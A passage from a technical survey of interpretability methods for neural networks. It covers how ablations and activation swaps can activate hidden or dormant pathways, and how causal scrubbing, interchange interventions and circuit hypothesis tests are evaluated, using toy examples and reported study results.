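The first four steps need a replacement value within the part's normal range. If P were set to zero, step 3 would lead us to count R among the parts that repair the toy network, and step 4 would seem to confirm it.

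## Checking whether a removal opens routes the model does not normally use

When we zero P in the toy network with u = +1, the output y keeps its normal value of 0.5 only because R becomes active. If we also hold R at 0, y becomes −1.5. The result of zeroing P therefore depends on a route that the intact network never uses.

Most research on this problem replaces activations to change a model's answer, rather than switching parts off to remove information. A typical experiment tries to make a model treat a singular subject as plural. Both procedures can feed later parts of a network values they don't normally receive, but a finding about one may not apply to the other.

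### Activations that no ordinary input produces

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call an altered activation divergent if the unmodified model never produces it on inputs of the intended class. They prove that divergence is hard to avoid when a researcher replaces some of the numbers in a layer's output with numbers from its output on another input.

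Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and its natural outputs fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). If we take the first number from the natural output (1, 0) and the second from the natural output (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Mixing outputs this way is guaranteed to produce a natural output only if every combination of individually possible values is also possible. Li and Janson made this argument informally when they objected to resampling.

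Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three common methods in language models of 7 to 8 billion weights:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation
- replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it
- swapping learned directions between two inputs

Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. The baseline was the distance between two sets of natural activations. All three methods produced distances above this baseline, including methods that changed the model's behaviour as intended. Grant and colleagues add that this doesn't invalidate the methods, because the difference may not affect the later parts of a model.

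### Harmless changes and hidden pathways

In the toy network, P normally outputs 4 or 2, so setting it to 6 or 0 moves it 2 away from the nearest normal value. When P is 6, R stays at 0 and y is 1.5, but when P is 0, R becomes active and reverses the sign of what P and Q produce together. The distance alone is therefore not enough to predict how later parts of the network will react, which is what matters for this check.

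The clearest harmless case is a change that later parts cannot detect at all. Let ψ be the rest of the network after some layer, and X a set of natural activations at that layer. Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null-space as

N(ψ, X) = every change v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X

A matrix that turns many numbers into fewer always allows such changes, because some combinations of its inputs cancel out. But whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. For u = +1, setting P to 6 is harmless if we only want to know which answer the network favors, since y stays positive, but misleading if we want to know how strongly the network favors it.

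Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it undermines the claim, mainly by activating a hidden pathway. A hidden pathway, such as R, is any unit, direction or sub-circuit that is inactive on natural activations in a given context but becomes active and affects behaviour under an intervention.

Their worked example has three units that receive four numbers. The network answers "class A" if the sum of the units' outputs is positive. The third unit outputs max(0, a + b − c − d), where a to d are the four numbers. Class A inputs produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to a class B activation should turn B into A:

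| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first class B case, the whole result comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. In the second, the three units take exactly the values they have on an ordinary class A input, so Grant and colleagues go too far in concluding that the intervention works only by activating unit 3. The same intervention can succeed by the normal route on one input and by one the model does not normally use on another, and an average success rate would not show the difference.

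A hidden pathway may also affect behaviour only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a background signal that favours it. After the intervention on the first class B case, the network outputs A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is above that. Without the intervention, a signal below 1 would never produce C. An experimenter who tested only weak signals would see nothing wrong. Because nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that later parts of the network could detect and testing the intervention in varied contexts.

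Their proposed remedy is to train interventions to stay close to natural activations. For each altered activation ĥ, they average the natural activations that have the properties ĥ is supposed to have. Calling this average h*, they add the following term to the quantity that training minimises:

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

The term is small when ĥ is close to h* and points in the same direction. In a 7-billion-parameter model, giving the term a small weight reduced divergence without making the intervention less successful. In an artificial classification task, a version of the term restricted to the relevant directions reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and worked better on classes outside the training set.

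This lowers the risk, but Grant and colleagues say it cannot guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. It penalises harmless divergence as well as harmful divergence, and they had no general method for telling them apart. It also doesn't help someone who zeroes a head, because a fixed replacement value leaves nothing to train.

### A dormant route inside one layer

An earlier argument concerned interventions on directions. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's activations, and a researcher can change that combination while leaving everything perpendicular to it alone. If h is the activation on the current input, h′ the activation on another input, and v a direction of length 1, the altered activation is

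h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an intervention can produce the expected answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their example is a network with an input x, three hidden values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and an output y = 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The value h₁ is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The value h₂ is dormant, meaning that changing it would change the output, but it normally stays at 0. The network therefore passes x to the output only through h₃.

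To make the network treat x = 1 as if it were 5, we could change h₃, or we could change the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, unmodified | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 5, unmodified | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, changed along h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, changed along h₁ + h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both interventions give 5. In the last row, the disconnected value h₁ differs between the inputs, and the dormant value h₂ turns that difference into an effect on the output. Changing either one alone to its value for x = 5 would not change the output.

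Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the missing-name task. It lies in an MLP block between the heads that signal which name to ignore and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this block. Makelov's group used distributed alignment search (DAS), which relies on gradient descent, to find a direction that carries the order of the two names. They then swapped its value between prompts with opposite orders. In the table below, a removal of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

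| What they swapped | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP block's whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the block's final matrix discards. This matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it discards at least three-quarters of the dimensions. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later part of the model, so Makelov and colleagues defined the disconnected part there as the part that does not affect the name movers' queries.

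The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part, while the one in the MLP block loses most of its effect. Swapping the block's whole activation makes the right answer slightly more likely, so the block does not normally carry the order of the names in a way that decides the answer. The researchers also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, which cannot come from anything the block had learned.

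They found similar results for facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. They argue that edits can also activate a dormant route, which explains why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. They expect such directions in every MLP block that lies between two parts of a model that pass information to each other.

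### The dispute over how much this matters

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They say these directions reflect how a network can represent information, and argue that the test for a disconnected part can wrongly rule out a sound direction.

Their example is h₃ in the three-value network. The output depends only on the combination 2h₂ + h₃, so part of the h₃ direction is disconnected. When Wu and colleagues remove that part and change x = 1 towards x = 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

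This number depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' formula uses directions of length 1, and if we stretch the remainder of h₃ to that length, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this example rescaling weakens it. Their broader point still holds, because the test cannot identify the right direction in this network with or without rescaling. The false direction, h₁ + h₂, also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, a better result than the sound direction's 1.8. The test can use more information in GPT-2 small, where the matrix keeps 768 combinations instead of one.

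Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from real models. The direction in the MLP block flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. The directions they found in the residual stream flipped about 70%. They object that the logit difference can halve without any change in behaviour, for example when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The objection is fair, but the example is not typical, because GPT-2 small usually favours the right name far more strongly. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts share the task, so one part that removes half the difference matters even if it flips few answers.

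The objection to the experiments on facts seems stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so the search may only have found a direction that produces one particular answer. A direction that represented a landmark's location should also work for landmarks outside the training data.

The result from swapping the whole MLP block shows that it would be wrong to infer from the 46.7% that the block normally carries the order of the names. But experiments on two tasks in two versions of GPT-2 can't show how often researchers make such mistakes.

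### Hidden pathways planted in real models

In a trained model, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted neuron computes

a(x) = max(0, s(x) − b), where b = the largest natural value of s + a margin

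Here s(x) measures how far a later layer's activation extends in a chosen direction. On every prompt in the benchmark, s stays below b, so the neuron outputs 0 and the model behaves as before. R has the same form. If s is −p, its largest natural value is −2. Adding a margin of 1 sets b to −1, so the neuron outputs max(0, −p + 1), which is R's rule.

In one task the model chose "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other it chose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Each intervention changed an activation and counted as successful if the model then gave the answer appropriate to the other subject. Liu and Chen repeated each successful intervention with the planted pathways switched off. If the answer reverted, the original success had come from the wrong mechanism.

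They planted four types of pathway:

- silent, made of new neurons that write directly towards an answer
- hijacked, which send an extra signal into one existing neuron
- distributed, which spread the signal over 64 existing neurons
- in-range, which spread it over 128 neurons but keep each of them within its natural range

The experiments included 1,405,500 interventions, counting checks and runs on unmodified models. Some replaced the whole activation at one position with its value from the other prompt. Others added a multiple of the difference between class averages, or changed the activation along a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS), sometimes by several times the normal amount.

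### Why distance doesn't identify the wrong mechanism

An obvious way to look for wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far each altered activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tested several distance measures on successful interventions. The score is again AUC, which here is the chance that a wrong-mechanism success looks more suspicious than a genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5.

On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and the type of pathway. Successes from the wrong mechanism were therefore usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. On the agreement task, no score exceeded 0.62. Another distance, which accounts for how natural activations vary, did better in some models and worse in others. The same was true of a test based on one that Grant and colleagues had suggested.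 This test adds the unnatural part of an altered activation to ordinary runs and records the change in output.

Liu and Chen offer a plausible reason for the scores below 0.5. A small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger change. A researcher who kept only the interventions closest to natural activations might then discard more genuine successes than false ones.

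### Holding later parts to their natural range

Their alternative measures how much of the decision depends on unusual activity in later parts. For each later neuron, they record its range in ordinary runs that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention and, layer by layer, move any neuron outside its range back to the nearest limit. The score, called hidden-pathway contribution, is

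HPC = max(0, sign(d) × (d − d_held)) / d_typical

where d is the logit difference after the intervention, d_held is the logit difference when the later neurons stay in range, and d_typical is the median size of the logit difference in ordinary runs. A score of 0 means that holding the neurons in range doesn't weaken the decision. A score above 1 means that it loses more than a typical logit difference.

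In the toy example with u = +1, zeroing P gives d = 0.5. Holding R at 0 as well gives d_held = −1.5, and d_typical is 0.5, so the score is (0.5 + 1.5)/0.5 = 4. This strict version of the test holds only units that are almost never active in ordinary runs. The broader version also holds Q at −0.5, its only value when the normal output is positive, which gives y = −3.5 and a score of 8.

The following table gives the range of AUCs over the four models and two tasks:

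| Planted pathway | Nearest natural activation | Strict HPC | Broad HPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Hijacked | 0.25–0.60 | 0.54–0.77 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.51–0.73 | 0.82–0.96 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.48–0.58 | 0.39–0.94 |

The broad version scores at least 0.82 for the first three types of pathway. But these pathways all push individual neurons outside their natural range, which is what the broad version detects. For silent pathways, holding a planted neuron at 0 nearly repeats the operation that produced the label. Liu and Chen therefore treat these results as a check that the method works at all.

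The scores are also averages over many set-ups and can vary considerably. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions for the gender task in GPT-2 small, the scores for the same three types of pathway were only 0.68 to 0.77. Rerunning one set-up on a different graphics card changed the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853 and lowered the broad version's score from 0.86 to 0.76.

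No version reliably detects hidden in-range pathways, which are the harder kind because only the combination of neuron values is unnatural. On the three larger models, the broad version scored between 0.39 and 0.70. Another version first moves each layer's activations towards a combination typical of the 30 most similar natural ones. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but on the gender task it scored only 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for GPT-2 small.

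### Searches that find the wrong route

Training an intervention to produce the expected answer makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways (silent, hijacked or distributed), those pathways supplied more than half of the decision in 81–100% of DAS's successes on the gender task. On the agreement task, that share ranged from 0.2–7% in GPT-2 small to 47–76% in Qwen. GPT-2 small has its own strong signal for agreement, so DAS was less likely to use a planted one.

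DAS was also barred from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In GPT-2 small, it still succeeded on 12–26% of gender examples with these three types of pathway, and the planted pathways caused every success. A success rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how the model normally works.

For GPT-2 small, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced reliance on planted pathways. On the gender task, the share of successes that relied mainly on these pathways dropped from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the penalty doesn't make a DAS search trustworthy when the search can't use the real signal. When the directions carrying that signal were barred, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

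### What happens in unmodified models

The planted pathways show that a method can mislead, but not how often real models contain similar pathways. Liu and Chen therefore ran the same kinds of intervention on the unmodified models, adding the missing-name task for three of them. They counted the successes with a broad HPC score above 1. For the standard interventions, the share was at most 0.8% for every combination of model, task and method. Replacing a whole activation with its value from the other prompt never produced such a case.

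Barring DAS from the most likely directions produced a few suspicious results. With only the strongest component and DAS's original direction excluded, none of the 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B scored above 1. In Qwen, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task did. All 59 came from interventions at the last word that pushed normally active neurons outside their usual range, rather than activating normally silent ones.

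These may be real examples of the wrong mechanism, but Liu and Chen can't confirm that without a known answer. Restraining later neurons can also cause changes elsewhere, including self-repair, so d_held imperfectly measures what the unusual activity contributed.

The low rates are evidence only against hidden pathways that can be detected in individual neurons. On models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80–94% of the successes that came through the wrong mechanism when the pathways were silent, hijacked or distributed, but no more than 2.6% when they were in-range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it misses routes through attention heads or other words.

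### What carries over to switching parts off

The dormant-route argument also applies when we switch off a direction. In Makelov and colleagues' three-value network with x = 1, setting the h₁ + h₂ direction to zero changes the hidden values to 0.5, −0.5 and 1, so the output falls from 1 to 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0. The direction looks necessary, even though neither h₁ nor h₂ affects the output in any ordinary run. Replacing all three values with those from another input avoids this problem, because h₂ stays at 0.

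Switching off whole heads or blocks rules out this kind of mixing within a part, but later parts can still react abnormally, as R does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of removing blocks from a vision model, warns that removal itself changes the kind of input a network receives.

The benchmark's percentages don't apply as easily to removals, because Liu and Chen did not set parts to zero or to their mean. They did swap whole activations, which corresponds to removals that use counterfactual values. They found no suspicious cases among those swaps, which is mildly reassuring about replacing one activation on these tasks. But this is little evidence about testing a circuit by switching off everything outside it, since that changes far more of the network at once.

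Swapping a part's value can also give a different result from removing the part, for reasons unrelated to hidden pathways. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows this for a simple sum of contributions. A swap changes the output by the difference between the part's contributions on two inputs, while removal subtracts its full contribution on the current input. Suppose two parts each contribute +1 on one input and −2 on another, and the sign of the total decides the answer. On the first input, removing either part leaves +1, so neither looks necessary. Swapping in either part's value from the other input gives −1 and reverses the answer.

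The warning about searches probably applies to pruning too, since pruning can also select neurons that were inactive in the original run. Similarly, the optimal constant of 1/3 for P works only because R cancels an error. A researcher who searches for a mask or a replacement value therefore has reason to check activity later in the network, even when the result looks excellent.

The range test needs little adaptation, because it requires only ordinary runs and the ability to hold later parts at chosen values. It can also help to explain a failure. For u = −1, zeroing P changes y from −0.5 to 0.5. R causes this change of sign, since y is −1.5 when R is also held at 0. Without that check, the failure could look like a loss of information the network needed. The correct sign with R held at 0 is a coincidence, though, because P is still at 0 and y would also be −1.5 for u = +1. To find out whether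 the network needs P's signal, we have to repeat the removal with P set to a value that leaves R inactive, such as P's mean of 3.

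## Testing the explanation against resampled inputs, rival explanations and models with known workings

A list of parts can pass every check so far even if the explanation of what those parts do is false. In the toy network, someone might correctly report that P and Q matter on ordinary inputs and R does not, but claim that Q strengthens P's signal when it actually halves it. To test such a claim, researchers use it to predict what will happen when they swap activations between inputs. They also have to consider other explanations that predict the same results.

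### Causal scrubbing

If a head conveys only which name occurs twice in a sentence, its output on one sentence that repeats "John" should serve as well as its output on any other sentence that repeats "John". Causal scrubbing, the 2022 method that Gao and colleagues' sparse circuits do not fully pass, applies this reasoning to a whole explanation at once:

1. Write the account as a graph. Each node stands for a quantity that the model supposedly computes, such as the repeated name, and the arrows show which quantities depend on which.
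2. Match every node to a part of the model.
3. Choose a test input and work backwards from the output. Wherever the account says that a part conveys only a certain quantity, take the part's activation from another input on which that quantity has the same value.
4. Give every activation that the account leaves out its value on a random input.
5. Measure the loss, and repeat for many test inputs.

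If one part feeds two later parts, the experimenter can copy it, so that each copy gets a different input. The usual score is

share of loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − normal loss)

where the shuffled loss pairs each of the model's outputs with the right answer to some random input. As with a faithfulness score, the best value is 100%.

Resampling tests the claim that P doesn't matter by replacing P's output with its output on a random ordinary input, which is 4 or 2 with equal probability. For u = +1, y is then −0.5 half the time, which refutes the claim, whereas zeroing P would have supported it.

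The first section's false report, that the network passes P's signal straight to the output and Q plays no part, is harder to catch. Scrubbing keeps P's contribution of 1 and gives Q its value from a random input, so y is 0.5 or 1.5. The verdict depends on how we measure performance:

| Measure | Normal | Scrubbed | Everything resampled | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs with the right sign | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
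| Average margin for the right answer | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 200% |
| Average squared distance from the normal output | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |

The explanation scores perfectly when judged by the signs of its outputs, but no better than the claim that nothing matters when judged by their distance from the normal output. A researcher who wants to know how the model computes its actual numbers needs a measure like distance.

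### What passing and failing can tell us

Scrubbing uses an explanation only to decide which inputs can be swapped for one another. According to both "Q adds half of P's signal" and "Q subtracts half of P's signal", Q depends on u alone, so both allow the same swaps and both pass.

We can avoid this by writing Q's output as the value the account predicts plus an error, and exchanging only the error. Take u = +1. On the account that Q subtracts half the signal, the error is always 0 and y stays at 0.5. On the account that Q adds half, the predicted value is 0.5u and the error is −u. Exchanging the error then makes Q's output −0.5 or 1.5, so y is 0.5 or 2.5, and the false account fails on any measure that depends on the size of y.

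An explanation can also pass because it allows hardly any inputs to be swapped for one another. At the extreme, it could assign every input a different value at every node. No swaps would then be possible, and the scrubbed model would be identical to the original. Such a lookup table would pass for any network, so a good score is stronger evidence when the explanation allows many swaps.

A bad score shows that the account as written is wrong or incomplete, but not always where the problem is. Suppose two omitted parts contribute +3 and −3 on half the inputs, and −3 and +3 on the other half. If we replace both values with those from a single random input, they still cancel. If we draw a separate random input for each part, their sum is +6 or −6 half the time. Both experiments are legitimate, but the first tests the claim that the two parts together don't matter, while the second tests the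 claim that neither part matters.

### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing swaps activations that should be equivalent, while an interchange intervention swaps in an activation that should change the output and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables and maps the network's activations to those variables. They then set one variable to the value it takes on another input, replace the matching activations in the network with those from the same input, and compare the algorithm's output with the network's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree.

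Swapping in a part's value from another input can distinguish explanations of the toy network that look the same when we only remove parts. If we run the network on u = +1, keeping P's contribution but giving Q its value from u = −1, it outputs 1.5. An algorithm in which Q subtracts half the signal predicts 1.5, while one that halves P's signal without using Q predicts 0.5. If we compared only the signs of the outputs, both algorithms would score 100%.

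How strongly a high score supports an explanation depends on the kind of map used. Most researchers use linear maps because they assume that networks store features as directions. The definition of the test doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the maps aren't restricted in such a way.

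A map can itself compute what it is supposed to find in the network. Suppose one layer stores two yes/no inputs, a and b, and the next layer computes their "exclusive or". Someone claims that the first layer has already computed it. Their map converts the pair (a, b) into the pair (exclusive or of a and b, a). To set the exclusive or to a new value, the map keeps a and changes b as needed. The later layer then gives the predicted answer every time, so the claim gets a perfect score even though the first layer computed nothing. A linear map could not do this, because no weighted sum of a and b equals their exclusive or.

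Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the restriction to linear maps, there is no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy. Interchange tests with linear maps still have some value, because a restricted map can fail. But their results depend on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and linear maps can mislead too, as Makelov and colleagues' direction in the MLP block did. A sensible control is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If the map succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is little evidence of what training produced.

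### Several explanations of one network

In the six-neuron "exclusive or" network from the first section, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that performed perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent ways to assign logic gates to its neurons, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also started with two different algorithms for exclusive or and found 159 ways to map them perfectly onto the network, including some for each algorithm.

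Counting these rivals overstates how much some of them differ. In the toy example, with mean replacements, four of the seven possible circuits get the sign right on both inputs: P alone, P with Q, P with R, and all three. Of these, only P with Q and all three give the exact output, and preferring the smaller circuit selects P with Q. Méloux and colleagues report, however, that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise quite different account.

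More neurons made the problem worse. As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These are undercounts, because the search skipped large circuits. Training one network on more tasks, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations. This offers some hope for language models, since they use the same parts for many tasks.

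Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Those layers had only three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about much larger networks.

Two circuits can also differ without being rival explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, a copying task. After seeing a sequence such as A B C D, the model has to supply D when A B C appears again. They sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training text, and added a control condition that sampled tokens according to their frequency. They ran ACDC, a search that removes the connections with the least effect on the output, three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

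Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds one of many interchangeable sets of connections, and that small differences in the input determine which one. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, as if the models had separate machinery for rare and common tokens. But connections that the search had found for only one band also improved performance on the others, and even repeated runs on the same band produced different circuits. In every model above 70 million weights, a core of connections common to most bands kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

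To check that the procedure could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of parts, and the procedure detected the difference. This makes the negative result for token frequency more believable, although the test could reliably detect only advantages of at least roughly 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

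The result also depended on testing individual connections. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected parts, as many studies do, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. The title's "one mechanism" goes a little beyond the evidence. A shared core can be enough for every band without being all that the model uses, and Makou and colleagues did not look for specialisation between positions in the text or between features inside a part.

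### Random circuits as a baseline

A circuit's score is easier to interpret next to the scores of circuits that nobody has any reason to believe in. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this idea and three stricter requirements into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
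- Independence: with the circuit switched off, performance on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance on it.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path added to it.

They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. Two came from networks compiled with Tracr. The other four were the missing-name circuit, the Python docstring circuit, an induction circuit that continues repeated sequences, and one that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

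| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Missing name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass means only that the data did not contradict the requirement, so a weak test is easy to pass. Shi and colleagues say they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation. The failures are more informative. About 20% of the connections in the missing-name circuit and half of those in the later-year circuit could be removed without making the circuit less faithful.

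They built 100 random circuits of each size by adding random paths from input to output until each circuit had the required number of connections. A candidate circuit had to beat at least 90% of them. The missing-name and later-year circuits did so even when the random circuits were nine-tenths the size of the whole model. This rules out the idea that these circuits are arbitrary, but the test is easier to pass than it sounds, because removing a random tenth of a model will often break something essential.

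Shi and colleagues also found that removing each of the four learned circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from outside it. When the random connections could come from anywhere in the model, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage.

When Shi and colleagues used counterfactual values, removing the missing-name or later-year circuit changed performance more than removing the entire model did. The toy example shows how this can happen. If we hold only P's direct contribution to the output at its mean, Q still subtracts 0.5, so y is −0.5, a whole unit from its normal value of 0.5. With everything at its mean, y is 0, only half a unit away. The effect disappeared when they used zeros, and they conclude that a circuit cannot be judged solely by the damage from removing it.

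### Repeating the search on scrambled data

Random circuits are too weak a comparison when the candidate circuit was chosen through a long search. If a researcher tries thousands of sets of attention heads, the best will look good partly by luck. It is fairer to compare the candidate with the best of an equal number of random circuits.

*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), a study of machine learning on repeated measurements, compares two ways of testing a winning candidate on data containing no real effect. With eight candidates, scrambling the data only after choosing the winner gave a false positive 24% of the time, compared with 4% when the whole choice was repeated on every scrambled version. With a single candidate, the two methods coincided.

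Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, applied the stricter method to attention heads. Each prompt contains 200 letters, a mixture of Bs and Cs, followed by 50 As and a request to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is right. They sought to explain how much the logit difference between the words changes when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. In Pythia-410M, a search narrowed 384 heads to 192, then to 48, and then built a set of at most 12. Zeroing the chosen heads removed 65.5 to 91.6% of the effect, depending on how the letters were arranged.

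To test whether the search could have produced such a result by chance, Li and colleagues randomly swapped the labels "many Bs" and "few Bs" within matched pairs of prompts and reran the entire search. They did this 99 times, and none of these runs matched the real one. Counting the real run among the 100 gives p = 0.01, the lowest value that 99 repetitions allow. The test was possible only for the arrangement with letters in random order, because the other three arrangements each had just one distinct pair of prompts.

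The null hypothesis is easy to reject. Swapping labels at random makes the average difference between "many" and "few" small, and by definition the test statistic cannot exceed the size of that difference. The result therefore shows that the number of Bs affects the model and that the chosen heads influence the effect, but not that another set of heads would do worse. Li and colleagues say it doesn't prove that the mechanism is unique. A stricter test would repeat the search with the chosen heads excluded.

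Their evidence from a new task is more impressive. They gave the model 16 short reports and asked which of two states more of them supported, such as whether an item was open or closed. Zeroing eight heads chosen using only the letter prompts, with "yes" and "no" as the answers, lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Zeroing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and zeroing heads chosen using the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2. The experiment doesn't show whether the heads chosen using the letter prompts weigh evidence in both tasks or simply help to produce "yes" and "no".

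### Models whose workings are known

Like the toy example, compiled models such as Tracr's have known rules, but they are real transformers. Semi-synthetic models are trained, but their makers specify which circuit should carry out the task.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits gets the better faithfulness score. They used ten semi-synthetic models from a collection called InterpBench, and four tasks in ordinary language models. Starting from the known or published circuit, they replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the components with others, keeping the circuit the same size.

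They judged every circuit by two measures. The first, the faithfulness score, was the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's on 100 prompts. The second was how often the circuit gave the model's own answer on a different 100 prompts, with resampled values for everything outside the circuit. For the later-year task, any later year counted. They called it a misranking when the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second measure.

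Altered circuits often scored higher than the known one when values were replaced with zeros, but rarely when they were replaced with resampled values. In one semi-synthetic model, this error occurred in 71.7% of comparisons with zeros and 1.1% of the same comparisons with resampled values. The altered circuits that scored higher with zeros gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the known circuit.

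Geng and colleagues then compared pairs of circuits that four automatic search methods had found. The misranking rates were:

| Replacement value for the score | Semi-synthetic models | Ordinary language models |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Mean | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zero | 28.9% | 41.2% |

The second measure always used resampled values, which favors scores based on resampling. Many misrankings with resampled values were also tiny. Among the edited circuits, the typical loss was 1 percentage point or less, which could easily be chance with 100 prompts. With zeros, the typical loss was about 14 points, so the warning about zeros has much stronger support.

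Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the altered signals that a circuit receives from everything outside it. For each of 100 misranked pairs, they made up to 50 attempts to correct the ranking by restoring the normal signals on some of the omitted connections. They succeeded in 96 cases, and the corrections held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. This supports their explanation, though a search with that many attempts might also overturn correct rankings.

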